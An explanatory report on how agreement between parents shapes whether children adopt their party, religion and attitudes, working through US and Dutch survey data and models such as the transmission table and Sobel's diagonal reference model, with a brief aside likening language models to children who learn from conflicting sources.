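# How agreement between parents affects the passing on of party, religion and attitudes

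## What parents pass on and how studies record it

Since the 1950s, political scientists and sociologists of religion have studied how parents pass on their politics and faith to their children. Laurie DeRose, in *When It Comes to Religion and Politics, Parents Are More Influential*, describes a review of surveys by Alan Cooperman of the Pew Research Center, a polling organisation. It found that American parents pass on their party and their religion with success rates above 80% for each. Yet only 16% of parents told Pew it was very or extremely important that their children share their party, and 35% said the same of their religious beliefs.

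The rate varies from home to home, partly because children take on a parent's position more often when both parents hold it. Some of that difference is arithmetic, since the child of a Democrat and a Republican cannot match both. It is much less obvious whether disagreement lowers the rate any further, and what children become if they follow neither parent. Cooperman's review covered parents of different religions but, as DeRose notes with some regret, not parents of different parties.

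*Transmission* means a child coming to hold a parent's party, religion or attitude because of that parent's influence. That influence is hard to establish, since a Baptist daughter of a Baptist mother in a Baptist town may have got her religion from the town. *Fidelity* is how closely the child reproduces what the parent holds. If a Baptist mother goes to church every week and her daughter, also a Baptist, goes only at Christmas, the religious label has been passed on with higher fidelity than the practice.

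In a *matched home*, both parents hold the same position on the trait being studied. In a *mixed home*, they hold different positions, as when one parent is religious and the other has no religion. The *match rate* is the percentage of children who hold the same position as a given parent. If 60 out of 100 children of Catholic mothers call themselves Catholic, the match rate with the mother is 60%. The match rate measures only resemblance, some of which is due to chance. In a country split evenly between two parties, a child would agree with a stranger's mother half the time.

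*Party identification* is the party a person thinks of as their own, whether or not they voted for it at the last election. American surveys usually ask people whether they consider themselves Republican, Democrat or independent, and then ask the independents which party they lean towards. In 2026 Pew Research Center found that 57% of US adults named one of the two parties and another 34% only leaned towards one. How researchers classify leaners therefore determines whether a Democratic mother and an independent father who leans Democratic count as agreeing.

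Religious labels have the same problem. Pew Research Center's *Religious intermarriage* (2025) counts a Baptist and a Lutheran as matched, but a Lutheran and a Catholic as mixed. Beliefs also differ a good deal in some matched marriages and very little in some mixed ones. Among married people whose spouse has the same religion, 62% said the two of them held very similar religious beliefs, compared with 21% of people in mixed marriages.

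### Social learning theory

The usual account of why children resemble their parents is social learning theory, which the psychologist Albert Bandura developed in the 1960s and 1970s. According to the theory, people learn by watching others and keep up behaviour that earns approval. For example, a child sees her father groan at a politician on television or her mother say grace before dinner, copies it, and gets a smile. The more often, clearly and consistently a parent displays a position, the more closely the child should copy it.

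Parents who agree show their child the same position more often and don't show an opposing one. They also seem to talk about it more. In a Pew Research Center survey, 43% of people in same-religion marriages said they discuss religion with their spouse at least weekly, compared with 16% of those in mixed marriages. This fits the theory, but disagreement may not be the main reason for the gap, since people who care little about religion may be more willing to marry outside it. The theory predicts that parents who agree are more likely to pass on their position, but not how much more likely. It is consistent with a simple average of the two parents' influence, and also with an additional penalty for disagreement.

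### Three ways to collect the data

To find out whether agreement matters, a researcher needs to know where the mother, the father and the child each stand. The cheapest way is to ask the child about all three, usually after the child has grown up. For *One-in-Five U.S. Adults Were Raised in Interfaith Homes* (2016), Pew Research Center asked adults who had brought them up and what religion each of those people had. A single interview with each adult is enough to sort homes into matched and mixed and to compare how the children turned out, and homes that later broke up stay in the sample. But both parents' positions come from the memory of the person whose resemblance to them is being studied, so errors in recall can distort the comparison. Recall also works only for things a child could see. Plenty of adults can name the party their mother supported in 1985, but hardly any could place her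 on a scale of trust in government.

Questioning one parent as well as the child gives a study the parent's own answer instead of the child's memory, and it works for any attitude that fits in a questionnaire. But if nobody asks about the other parent, the study can't tell mixed homes from matched ones and so can't show anything about agreement. The interviewer can ask the parent to answer for the spouse, but spouses do not always give the same account of a home. In marriages between a religious and a non-religious partner, 16% of the religious partners told Pew Research Center that their child was being raised with no religion, compared with nearly 40% of the non-religious partners. Similarly, 29% of wives said they were mainly responsible for their children's religious upbringing, but only 15% of husbands said their wives were.

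The remaining option is to question the child and both parents separately. Researchers call these three people a *triad*. Because each person reports their own views, triads provide the best evidence on what happens when a mother and father actually differ. They are expensive, and they leave out every home where a parent has died, moved away or refused to take part. Like the cheaper designs, they also show resemblance but not its cause.

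### The Michigan study

The best-known project to use parents' own answers began in 1965. Researchers at the University of Michigan, led by the political scientist M. Kent Jennings, questioned 1,669 students in their last year of high school across the United States and interviewed their parents separately. They interviewed one parent in most homes, but both parents in a random part of the sample. These two-parent interviews supply the study's evidence on parents who differ. The researchers returned to the former students over the following decades and in 1997 also questioned the former students' own children, so the project covers three generations.

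Jennings, Stoker and Bowers (2009), in *Politics across Generations*, used it to compare the late teenagers of 1965 with those of 1997. Their measure of resemblance is a coefficient that stands at 0 when a parent's answer is no help in predicting the child's, and at 1 when the two line up perfectly. Party and religion pass from parent to child more reliably than most political attitudes do, and on trust in government the resemblance is weak. (Coefficients of this kind are on a different scale from match rates, so they cannot be set directly beside the 80% in Cooperman's review.)

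Social learning theory would predict this ranking. Children repeatedly encounter a party under the same name and a religion in the same building on the same weekly schedule, but trust in government has no such fixed form. A teenager may hear a parent complain about Washington for years without learning whether the complaint is about the current president or about government in general.

Each coefficient, though, pairs a child with one parent and leaves the other out, so it averages over matched and mixed homes. Some invented numbers show what gets lost. Suppose that 75 homes out of 100 are matched, and in 80% of them the child agrees with the parent in the study. The other 25 are mixed, and there the child agrees with that parent 40% of the time. The study will record an overall match rate of 70%:

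0.75 × 80% + 0.25 × 40% = 70%

If the transmission rate is 80% in 75 homes where the parents agree and 40% in 25 mixed homes, the overall rate is 70%. A study that records only the overall rate would find the same 70% in a country where the rate was 70% in every home and agreement between parents made no difference. If the number of mixed homes in the first country fell from 25 to 10 out of 100, the overall rate would rise to 76%, although no parent had become more persuasive.

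The same problem affects correlation coefficients, although they are not strict weighted averages of this kind because they also depend on how widely the answers spread. If the coefficient for religion rose from one generation to the next, the later parents might have had more influence, or more of them might have married someone about as religious as themselves. It is impossible to tell which from figures that cover only one parent.

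### How common mixed homes are

This averaging hides more when more homes are mixed, and religiously mixed homes are a sizeable minority. In the survey that Pew Research Center published in 2016, about one in five US adults had a religiously mixed upbringing. Roughly 10% grew up with two people of different religions, and 12% with one person with a religion and one without. The mixed share was 13% in the oldest generations, 19% among Baby Boomers, 20% in Generation X and 27% among Millennials. Pew's total includes the 14% of adults who grew up with a single parent, none of whom can count as mixed. Without them, the overall mixed share is about a quarter. PRRI, another American polling organisation, reports in *Family Religious Dynamics and Interfaith Relationships* that 21% of Americans said their parents or guardians came from different religious backgrounds.

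The newest figures describe couples, many of whom have no children at home. Pew Research Center reported in 2025 that 26% of married adults had a spouse of a different religion, almost the same as in 2014. Half of these marriages paired a Christian with someone of no religion. Among unmarried people living with a partner, 38% had a partner of a different religion. PRRI found a much lower share, 17%, for married and cohabiting people together, although the two surveys used similar questions. In both, one partner answered for the couple. Pew also used each partner's religion at the time of the survey, so a Christian who converted to Islam and married a Muslim counts as having a spouse of the same religion.

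The number of couples counted as mixed by party depends largely on whether "mixed" includes independents. The largest count is Hersh and Ghitza's *Mixed partisan households and electoral participation in the United States* (2018), which used voter files from the states where people register by party. The files do not record marriages, so Hersh and Ghitza inferred them from details such as a shared surname. The Institute for Family Studies' *Marriages Between Democrats and Republicans Are Extremely Rare* and the Voter Study Group's *Til Death Do Us Partisanship* relied on national surveys. The University of Michigan's *Love aligns?* (2024) summarises research by the psychologist Amie Gordon and her colleagues on more than 4,000 people, which provides the most recent figure by party.

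| Source | Couples | Partners differ in party | Democrat with Republican |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hersh and Ghitza | 18.3 million married couples, from voter files | 29% | 9% |
| Institute for Family Studies | Married adults, 2017 | 23% | 4.5% |
| Institute for Family Studies | Married adults, 2020 | 21% | 3.6% |
| Voter Study Group | Married adults, 2019 | no figure | about 6% |
| University of Michigan | People in couples, 2024 publication | 23% | under 8% |

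Between a fifth and somewhat under a third of couples differ in party, and most of those pair a partisan with an independent. The Institute for Family Studies takes its two figures as a sign of decline, which may be right, but its 2020 survey had 3,000 respondents, not all of them married, and chance could produce a drop of one or two points. According to PsyPost's *Democrats rarely have Republicans as romantic partners and vice versa, study finds*, cross-party marriages are also more likely to end in divorce, so counts of intact couples will miss some children of mixed parents.

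In Hersh and Ghitza's files, 71% of couples match on party and 9% join a Democrat to a Republican. If the same men and women had paired off without regard to party, the figures would be about 34% and 28%. People who marry across party lines are therefore unusual, and may well be unusual in other ways that affect their children. The wife is the Democrat in two out of three of these marriages, which makes it hard to separate a mother's influence from a Democrat's. At a rate of 9%, a study with 400 triads would contain only about 36 such couples.

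Couples look less closely matched in polls that ask about political agreement instead of party. In YouGov's *Americans generally agree about politics with the people closest to them*, from October 2025, 72% of Americans with a partner said they and their partner completely or mostly agreed about politics, including 33% who said they completely agreed. In a 2026 follow-up, YouGov's *Republicans and Democrats are more likely than Independents to agree*, 27% said they completely agreed. Many couples who would count as matched by party evidently still disagree on some political issues.

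### Language models as learners

Language models, like children, learn from sources that contradict one another. A language model is a computer program that produces text by repeatedly predicting what comes next. It learns nearly everything it can do from text written by people and, increasingly, by other programs. In *pretraining*, the first stage, the model learns to predict the next piece of text across a very large collection, which will contain many statements that cannot all be true. In *fine-tuning*, further training on a smaller, chosen set of examples or judgements shapes how the model behaves, and the people who supply those judgements often disagree. Unlike a child, who knows which of two parents said what, a model in pretraining has millions of sources, often with no sign of who wrote them. Researchers can still make the same comparison in both cases. They can measure what learners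 do after consistent sources of each kind, average the two results, and check whether a learner with contradictory sources falls short of that average.

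## Calculating what to expect when two parents differ

Imagine a country with two parties, Blue and Red, where plenty of people support neither. Of the children of two Blue parents, 70% grow up Blue, 10% Red and 20% neither. Two Red parents get the mirror image: 10% Blue, 70% Red and 20% neither. Now take the homes with one Blue parent and one Red. If each parent has the same pull as in a matched home, and the two pulls average out, their children should divide like this:

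Blue: (70% + 10%) / 2 = 40%

Red: (10% + 70%) / 2 = 40%

Neither: (20% + 20%) / 2 = 20%

This is the *additive baseline*. The match rate with each parent falls from 70% to 40%, even though disagreement itself has no effect. The child is less likely to match a Blue mother only because the father is Red instead of Blue. Simple averaging alone would therefore lead a study to find lower match rates in mixed homes.

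Suppose instead that 30% of these couples' children turned out Blue, 30% Red and 40% neither. Then 60% share a parent's position, compared with the 80% that the baseline predicts. This 20-point shortfall is the *extra loss*. It consists of children who ended up with *third outcomes*, positions that neither parent holds, which here could be a small third party or no party.

Extra loss is separate from which parent has more influence. If 55% of the children of Blue mothers and Red fathers were Blue, 25% were Red and 20% were neither, the mothers would clearly have more influence, but 80% of the children would still have followed one parent or the other.

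A fair comparison between mixed and matched homes counts the same positions in both. In the example, 80% of children in mixed homes hold one parent's position or the other's, while 70% of children in matched homes hold their parents' shared position. But differing parents cover two of the three options and matched parents cover only one, so children of mixed homes are more likely to match a parent by chance. If parents had no influence, and 45% of everybody was Blue, 45% Red and 10% neither, 45% of children with two Blue parents would match them, and 90% of children with one Blue and one Red parent would match one of them. In the example, 80% of children with two Blue parents are either Blue or Red, and this is the figure to compare with the 80% or 60% in mixed homes.

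### The transmission table

The geneticist Luigi Luca Cavalli-Sforza and the biologist Marcus Feldman adapted the arithmetic of genetic inheritance to culture. Cavalli-Sforza, Feldman and colleagues (1982), in *Theory and Observation in Cultural Transmission*, applied it to traits that a person either has or lacks, such as going to church. For each trait there are four kinds of home, and the table records the chance *b* that a child has the trait in each. Here it is for being Blue, in a country where every parent who isn't Blue is Red:

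| Who is Blue | Chance that the child is Blue, no extra loss | Chance that the child is Blue, 20-point extra loss |
|---|---|---|
| Both parents | 70% | 70% |
| Mother only | 40% | 30% |
| Father only | 40% | 30% |
| Neither parent | 10% | 10% |

Some children are Blue even when neither parent is, 10% in this case. In the middle column a Blue mother adds 30 points to that and a Blue father adds another 30, and with both of them the figure is 10 + 30 + 30 = 70. When the contributions simply add up in this way, the four chances satisfy

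b(both) + b(neither) = b(mother only) + b(father only)

Both sides come to 80 in the middle column, but in the right-hand column they come to 80 and 60. The *List of Symbols* in Cavalli-Sforza and Feldman's 1981 book on cultural transmission uses B for this difference, the deviation from additivity. The condition can be checked without knowing which parent matters more. If mothers counted for more and the two middle rows read 55% and 25%, they would still add up to 80.

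B has a limitation, though, when the trait really is a yes-or-no matter. If one parent goes to church and the other doesn't, their child must do one or the other, so every child matches exactly one parent. A positive B then means that lone churchgoers pass on churchgoing less often than averaging predicts, and that their spouses pass on staying at home more often by the same amount. To find extra loss, a researcher needs questions with at least three answers and a separate table for each parent's position. In the example, Blue and Red each fall 10 points short of the baseline in mixed homes, which adds up to the 20.

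The 1982 study covered 203 triads of student, mother and father, and most of its 38 questions were answered yes or no. According to a later review of research methods, *How can you capture cultural dynamics?*, the study found that mothers' and fathers' contributions were mostly additive, and that having both parents share a trait had no additional effect. That counts against a large extra effect from parents agreeing. It doesn't rule out a moderate one, because if 50 of the 203 homes were mixed on some trait, chance alone would typically move B by about 15 points up or down.

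A recent Australian study shows the same difficulty with real percentages, although it compares parents with friends instead of mothers with fathers. In *Cultural transmission of attitudes and behaviours from parents, peers and grandparents*, Tamariz, Walker and colleagues (2026) sorted 582 students by whether their parents, their friends, both or neither scored above average on environmentalism. The share of students who scored above average themselves was 71.2% when both did, 51.3% when only the parents did, 54.1% when only the friends did and 38.4% when neither did. The "both" and "neither" percentages add up to 109.6 and the other two to 105.4, so B is about 4 points. With groups of this size, the standard error of B is about 8 points, so the result is consistent with perfect additivity but also with a bonus of 15 points or more.

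*A study of cultural transmission in Taiwan* (Chen, Cavalli-Sforza and Feldman, 1982) fitted an additive model to a survey of 1,000 students and found that older siblings were almost as important as mothers and fathers for many traits.

### The diagonal reference model

The transmission table handles one trait at a time and has no room for a family's class or region. The usual tool for larger surveys is the *diagonal reference model*, which the sociologist Michael Sobel devised for a different problem. Sobel (1985), in *Social Mobility and Fertility Revisited*, wanted to know whether moving from one social class to another affects how many children people have, over and above the influence of the class they left and the class they joined. Put the mother's position in place of the old class and the father's in place of the new one, and the problem is the same. Lay the homes out in a grid,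 with mothers' positions down the side and fathers' along the top, and the matched homes run along the diagonal. The model is

expected(i, j) = w × M(i) + (1 − w) × M(j) + d

The mother's position is *i* and the father's is *j*. M(i) is the average outcome in homes where both parents hold *i*, and M(j) is the average where both hold *j*. The weight *w* is the mother's share of the influence, from 0 to 1, so at 0.5 the parents count equally. The term *d* applies only in mixed homes and is the additional effect of disagreement. When *w* is 0.5 and *d* is zero, the formula gives the additive baseline. For the 30/30/40 result, *d* would be −10 points for Blue, −10 for Red and +20 for neither.

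An ordinary regression would give each parent's party its own coefficient and add the two together. In *Intergenerational Transmission of Political Party Preference in The Netherlands*, Nieuwbeerta and Wittebrood (1995) apply Sobel's model to Dutch school pupils and explain why ordinary regression works badly when most couples agree. If nearly every Blue mother has a Blue husband, researchers can separate her influence from his only by looking at the few mixed couples, so a handful of unusual families can shift the estimated influence from one parent to the other. The same coefficients also have to fit both mixed and matched homes, so they absorb part of any effect of disagreement, although they are supposed to measure each parent's own influence. In the diagonal model, the matched homes largely determine M(i) and M(j), leaving only *w* and *d* to be estimated from the mixed homes. Sobel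 also allows *w* to vary with the position, in case Catholic parents, for example, have more influence in a mixed marriage than Protestant ones.

For a choice among parties or religions, researchers usually average log-odds rather than percentages. The log-odds of Blue against neither is the logarithm of the ratio of the Blue percentage to the percentage with no party. In the invented country, the odds of Blue against neither are 70 to 20, or 3.5, for children of two Blue parents and 10 to 20, or 0.5, for children of two Red parents. The average of the two logarithms corresponds to odds of about 1.32. The odds of Red against neither are the same, so the predicted split for a mixed home becomes roughly 36% Blue, 36% Red and 27% neither.

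So the same matched homes give a baseline of 20% third outcomes on the percentage scale and 27% on the log-odds scale. If the true figure were 27%, a study using percentages would report an extra loss of 7 points, while a study using log-odds would report that disagreement made no difference. Each result would be correct on its own scale. The additive baseline in this report always averages percentages, so an estimate of *d* from a log-odds model isn't directly comparable with it.

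Sobel's model is now very common. Shi and Gugushvili (2025), in *Origin, destination, or mobility?*, reviewed 76 studies that use it, about a third of them on political preferences. But Fosse and Pfeffer (2025), in *Beyond the Diagonal Reference Model*, show that under plausible conditions the model pushes one kind of mobility effect towards zero, and that it identifies such effects only under extremely strong assumptions.

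The problem they describe concerns effects that have a direction. Suppose children become more devout when the mother is the more devout parent, and less devout when the father is. In the model, this is indistinguishable from mothers carrying more weight, so the estimate of *w* will rise and leave little for *d*. Extra loss has no direction, since it is the same whichever parent is Blue, so it is probably less exposed to this problem. Still, a finding that *d* is zero is weaker evidence than it appears, particularly in a sample with few mixed couples.

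For attitudes on a numerical scale, the model also does not distinguish between children who fall midway between their parents and children who each match one parent. If one parent scores 2 out of 10 and the other scores 8, the baseline for their children is an average of 5. That average could come from children who all score near 5, matching neither parent, or from equal numbers of children who score 2 and 8.

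### The case for weaker teaching in mixed homes

The additive baseline assumes that a parent has the same influence whether or not the other parent agrees. The economists Alberto Bisin and Thierry Verdier assume the opposite in *Beyond the Melting Pot* (2000). In their model, parents who share a religion or ethnic identity may succeed in teaching it to their children directly. If they fail, the children copy a role model picked at random from society, such as a teacher or a friend. Mixed couples cannot teach directly, so all their children copy somebody outside the home.

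Bisin and Verdier call this an extreme assumption, which they make to keep the mathematics simple. They need to assume only that matched couples teach more effectively than mixed ones. As evidence, they cite studies in which the children of mixed marriages had weaker religious commitments. They also cite Australian research by Hayes and Pittelkow, in which matched couples had no advantage after a statistical adjustment for how much parents discussed their beliefs with their children. If that holds generally, matched couples do better because they discuss religion with their children more, and a mixed couple who discussed it as much might be at no disadvantage.

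The two accounts can agree on matched couples and still predict very different results for mixed ones. Suppose that in the invented country, matched couples teach 60% of their children directly and the other 40% copy outsiders, of whom a quarter are Blue, a quarter Red and half neither. Two Blue parents then get 60% + 10% = 70% Blue children, 10% Red and 20% neither, as before. In the extreme version, the children of mixed couples have the same split as the outsiders: 25% Blue, 25% Red and 50% neither. The additive baseline is 40% Blue, 40% Red and 20% neither, so the extreme version puts an extra 30% of these children in the "neither" group.

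Bisin, Topa and Verdier (2004), in *Religious Intermarriage and Socialization in the United States*, relaxed the assumption. They let mixed couples teach directly with probability *m*, and split their successes evenly between the two parents' religions. For a mixed home of religions *i* and *j*, with Q(i) as the chance that an outside role model has religion *i*,

P(child has religion i) = m/2 + (1 − m) × Q(i)

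P(child has some other religion k) = (1 − m) × Q(k)

In the invented country, an *m* of 20% gives 30/30/40, and an *m* of 60%, the same as in matched homes, gives back the additive baseline. When *t* is the share whom matched couples teach directly, and is the same for both positions, the extra loss is

(t − m) × share of outsiders who hold neither parent's position

With *t* at 60%, *m* at 20% and half the outsiders in neither party, the extra loss is 40% × 50% = 20 points. If only 5% of outsiders held a third position, the same weakness in teaching would produce an extra loss of only 2 points. A small extra loss in a country with two dominant parties is therefore weak evidence of how well mixed couples teach, because their children may be copying neighbours who are nearly all Blue or Red too.

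### The American estimates

Bisin and colleagues fitted their model to marriages recorded from 1972 to 1996 in the General Social Survey, a long-running survey of American adults. They divided people into Protestants, Catholics, Jews and Others (about three-quarters of whom had no religion). They estimated *m* at 35%. Even where their religion was a tiny minority, matched Protestant and Catholic couples directly taught more than two-thirds of their children, and matched Jewish couples taught roughly 90%. The estimates imply that parents in all three religions strongly preferred their children to share their faith, Jewish parents most of all.

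Bisin and colleagues assumed in their equations that mixed couples teach less effectively, so these numbers don't prove it. A matched couple's success rate is *m* plus whatever the couple's own effort adds, while a mixed couple's is *m* alone. The estimated gap could have been zero, but it could never have favored mixed couples.

The raw percentages behind the estimates allow a direct check against the additive baseline. When both parents were Protestant, 91.8% of children were Protestant, 2.8% Catholic and 5.4% Other. When both were Catholic, 8.5% were Protestant, 85.7% Catholic, 5.4% Other and 0.3% Jewish. Averaging the two gives a baseline for homes with one Protestant and one Catholic parent of 50.1% Protestant, 44.3% Catholic and 5.6% anything else. The actual figures were 51.2%, 31.4% and 17.4%. Children who were neither Protestant nor Catholic were about three times as common as the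 baseline predicts. The Catholic share was 12.9 points lower than predicted, while the Protestant share was slightly higher.

The same calculation is possible for couples in which one partner belonged to the Other group. The last column gives the values from Bisin and colleagues' fitted model.

| Parents | Children with either parent's religion | Additive baseline | Extra loss | Fitted model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
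| Protestant and Catholic | 82.6% | 94.4% | 11.9 points | 82.6% |
| Protestant and Other | 90.0% | 96.3% | 6.3 points | 84.9% |
| Catholic and Other | 83.3% | 79.4% | −3.9 points | 67.6% |

The top row is decent evidence of extra loss. Third outcomes were almost equally rare whether both parents were Protestant or both were Catholic, so the baseline hardly changes if one parent has more influence than the other. But the survey asked about parents' religion only in 1988 and yielded just 1,232 usable cases. The published percentages imply that about 86 of these came from Protestant–Catholic homes, so the extra loss could be anywhere from about 4 to 20 percentage points.

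The 6 points for Protestant–Other homes could just barely be due to chance. The bottom row is uninformative because it can include only about two dozen people and its baseline depends heavily on *w*. That dependence arises because third outcomes made up 9% of the total in matched Catholic homes but 32% in matched Other homes. "Other" is also so broad that a child with no religion counts as matching a Buddhist father.

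The fitted model reproduces the Protestant–Catholic row almost exactly, but it was fitted to those figures. In the other two rows, it underestimates the share of children with a parent's religion by 5 and nearly 16 percentage points. Bisin and colleagues acknowledge that it fits mixed homes less well than matched ones. Part of the error may come from the even split between parents. In Protestant–Other homes, 71% of children were Protestant, but the model predicts 52%.

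A better test would compare places. Suppose the share of Blue outsiders is 10 points higher in one town than in another. If matched couples teach 60% of their children directly, the other 40% copy outsiders, so the share of Blue children in matched homes should be 4 points higher in the first town. On the additive view, the difference should be the same in mixed homes. If mixed couples teach only 20% directly, the difference in mixed homes should be 8 points. A survey could look for this even where third outcomes are rare, but it would need far more children of mixed couples than the General Social Survey had. Bisin and colleagues had too few to calculate children's religion separately for each state.

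## Party choice when parents support different parties

In 1965, interviewers for the Michigan study tried to question both parents of a random third of the students and succeeded in 430 cases. Jennings and Niemi (1966) published early results for the whole sample in *Family Structure and the Transmission of Political Values*. They paired each student with one parent at a time and counted anyone who only leaned towards a party as an independent.

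| Parent | Child Democratic | Child independent | Child Republican |
|---|---|---|---|
| Democrat | 65.9% | 26.8% | 7.3% |
| Independent | 29.4% | 53.2% | 17.2% |
| Republican | 12.7% | 36.5% | 50.8% |

The child of a Democrat and a Republican may also become an independent. Averaging the first and last rows suggests that about 32% of these children would be independents even if their parents' disagreement had no effect. This is only a rough baseline, because each row includes mixed homes as well as matched ones. Jennings and Niemi's more detailed figures give a baseline of about 11% if independents who lean towards a party are counted as its supporters.

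A HuffPost column reports that 44% of people from split-party homes are Democrats and 30% are Republicans, which leaves 26% who are neither. The 26% figure is far above one baseline and somewhat below the other, so it is hard to interpret without knowing how the survey classified independents who lean toward a party.

### The 430 triads

In *The Home as a Political Fortress*, Iyengar, Konitzer and Tedin reanalyzed the 430 triads by whether the parents agreed, this time counting leaners as partisans. When the parents agreed, 23.5% of the children held neither parent's position, compared with 24.7% when the parents differed. They conclude that agreement between parents made no difference to transmission in 1965.

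Jennings, Stoker and Bowers (1999) summarise the Michigan findings very differently in *Politics Across Generations*, an early version of their 2009 article. They write that agreement between parents substantially increased how closely children matched their parents.

When parents agreed, about 76% of children shared their position. When parents differed, about 75% of children shared the position of one parent or the other, an average of 38% for each parent. Children whose parents differed were therefore about half as likely to match a given parent, but about as likely to match at least one.

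Neither comparison measures the extra loss when parents differ, because those parents hold two of the three possible positions, leaving their child only one that neither holds. If the 23.5% who strayed from matched parents split evenly between the other two positions, about 12% of children in mixed homes would be expected to take the position neither parent held. The one-parent figures suggest a baseline nearer 18%, because the children of independents vary widely in the positions they take and about half of the mixed couples included an independent. The actual figure was 24.7%, which would mean an extra loss of roughly 7 to 13 points. But only about 115 of the 430 homes were mixed, so chance could move the result by 8 points in either direction.

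Some of the students may also have been wrong about whether their parents supported the same party. According to Iyengar and colleagues, 26% of the students in 1965 whose parent supported a party mistook a Democratic parent for a Republican or the reverse. A student who wrongly believes that both parents are Democrats is unlikely to feel torn between them.

### Cross-pressure among Dutch pupils

A child whose parents support different parties might respond by supporting none. The idea comes from a study of the 1940 US presidential election, in which Paul Lazarsfeld and his colleagues found that voters under *cross-pressure*, with influences pulling them towards different parties, were less likely to have a preference at all. Nieuwbeerta and Wittebrood reasoned that children might react similarly, since supporting no party avoids political conflict with either parent. They also expected the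 effect to be stronger the further apart the parents were politically.

Their data came from a 1991 survey of pupils aged 15 to 17 at 71 Dutch secondary schools. The pupils said which party they, their father and their mother would each vote for. They could choose Green Left, Labour (PvdA), D66, the Christian Democrats (CDA), the secular right-wing VVD, a group of small Protestant parties, or no preference.

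The analysis covered 5,148 pupils, 75% of whom had parents who supported the same party. In these matched homes, 71% of the children chose the parents' party. The rate ranged from 50% in Labour homes to 90% in homes that supported the small Protestant parties. In mixed homes, 34% of the children chose the father's party and 38% the mother's. (Fathers had slightly more influence on sons and mothers on daughters, but overall the two counted equally.)

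About 4% of the children had no party preference, whether or not their parents agreed. Nieuwbeerta and Wittebrood added a term for parental disagreement to their diagonal reference model, but it barely improved the fit. Contrary to their hypothesis, children whose parents disagreed were slightly more likely to have a party than the model predicted. A term for the political distance between the parents did no better. They rejected both hypotheses and suggested that these children may not feel pressured because their parents don't push them to choose a side.

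The analysis probably underrepresents children without a party, because it left out the 37% of the 10,248 pupils surveyed who gave no information about their parents' parties. Those pupils were probably the least interested in politics and the most likely to have no party themselves. Nieuwbeerta and Wittebrood knew that their sample overrepresented politically interested pupils. When they removed the remaining uninterested pupils, which made the imbalance worse, the conclusions stayed the same. This is somewhat reassuring, but it can't show how the missing pupils would have answered.

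They also make a good argument in the other direction. Every child in their mixed group had named a different party for each parent, so they all believed their parents disagreed. If cross-pressure left children without a party, the effect should have been clearer in this group than among children who had never noticed that their parents disagreed.

### Drift towards a centre party

Nieuwbeerta and Wittebrood tested for children having no party, but not for children supporting a party that neither parent supports. Their published percentages are detailed enough to compare each kind of mixed home with the additive baseline.

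In 195 homes, the father supported the VVD and the mother the Christian Democrats. Of the children in these homes, 77% chose one of those two parties. The share was also 77% among children of two VVD parents and 76% among children of two Christian Democrats, an average of 76.5%. Children whose parents were split between the two parties were therefore no less likely to choose one of them than children whose parents agreed.

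The result was very different when the father supported the VVD and the mother supported Labour. Only 36% of these children took either parent's party, against a baseline of 63%, while 35% chose D66, against a baseline of 21%. But there were just 40 such homes. In the 12 homes where the father supported Labour and the mother the VVD, 67% of the children followed one of them. Because both groups are small, it is safer to combine them, as the table below does for each pair of parties. The baseline and extra loss are calculated from the published percentages, giving both parents equal weight.

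| Parents' parties | Homes | Children with either parent's party | Additive baseline | Extra loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Labour and VVD | 52 | 43.2% | 63.0% | 19.8 points |
| Labour and Christian Democrats | 133 | 49.9% | 63.5% | 13.6 points |
| Green Left and either Christian Democrats or VVD | 58 | 50.1% | 72.8% | 22.7 points |
| Labour and Green Left | 120 | 61.6% | 67.0% | 5.4 points |
| Christian Democrats and VVD | 297 | 76.3% | 76.5% | 0.2 points |
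| Labour and D66 | 191 | 77.0% | 79.0% | 2.0 points |
| Christian Democrats and D66 | 182 | 82.3% | 85.5% | 3.2 points |
| VVD and D66 | 137 | 90.2% | 84.0% | −6.2 points |
| All mixed homes | 1,268 | 72.1% | 76.7% | 4.6 points |

The bottom row includes 98 homes with rarer combinations. The extra loss of 4.6 points in that row is probably real but small, with a margin of error of about 3 points. The average match rate with a given parent was 71% in matched homes and 36% in mixed ones. The baseline accounts for all but two or three points of that 35-point drop.

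Nearly all of the extra loss comes from couples on opposite sides of D66. Nieuwbeerta and Wittebrood averaged the pupils' own left–right positions by party, which placed D66 at 4.8, between Labour at 4.4 and the Christian Democrats at 5.8. In 246 homes, one parent supported Labour or Green Left and the other a party to the right of D66. In these homes, 49% of children supported a parent's party, against a baseline of 66%, and 31% supported D66, against a baseline of 21%. In the other 1,022 mixed homes, the extra loss was under 2 percentage points and could easily be due to chance.

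The result for the 246 homes doesn't depend on which parent had more influence. Even if every child had followed the parent whose kind of matched home produced more third outcomes, the baseline would be 59%. But the idea to divide couples at D66 came from looking at these figures, so it needs a test on other data.

D66 was gaining young voters from all kinds of homes at the time. It was chosen by 26% of the pupils, but by only 11% of fathers and 14% of mothers. The baseline allows for this, because D66 also attracted children whose parents supported the same party, including 28% of those with two Labour parents and 14% of those with two VVD parents. Children whose parents were on opposite sides of the centre shifted towards it more than the baseline predicts. They may have chosen D66 as a compromise. A Labour supporter who marries a VVD supporter may also be rather moderate already, in which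 case the child who picks D66 may be following the parents' views quite closely, though not their party.

Cross-pressure may therefore affect which party children choose even if it doesn't stop them choosing one. These outcomes are hard to separate in the American surveys, because "independent" is both the middle position and the answer for people who have no party. The Dutch percentages support the original rejection of the idea that cross-pressure leaves children with no preference. Across all mixed homes, 3.9% of children had no preference, against a baseline of 3.8%. In the 246 homes where the parents' parties were on either side of D66, the figure was 6% against a baseline of 3.5%, but that difference is within the range of chance.

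### The same homes on the log-odds scale

Nieuwbeerta and Wittebrood's model averages log-odds instead of percentages, which gives a much lower estimate for a party with almost no support in one of the two kinds of matched home. For example, 50% of children with two Labour parents supported Labour, compared with 2% of those with two VVD parents. For children with one Labour and one VVD parent, averaging the percentages gives Labour 26%. Averaging log-odds gives Labour about 16%, and gives D66, which had some support in both kinds of matched home, about 33%.

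| Parents' parties | Actual share with either parent's party | Baseline from percentages | Baseline from log-odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Labour and VVD | 43% | 63% | 44% |
| Labour and Christian Democrats | 50% | 64% | 45% |
| Christian Democrats and VVD | 76% | 77% | 64% |

On the log-odds scale, the drift to D66 is as expected, but more children with one Christian Democrat and one VVD parent stayed with their parents' parties than expected. Neither scale's predictions fit all three rows. On both scales, though, children of couples who straddled the centre followed their parents less, relative to the prediction, than children of two parents on the right.

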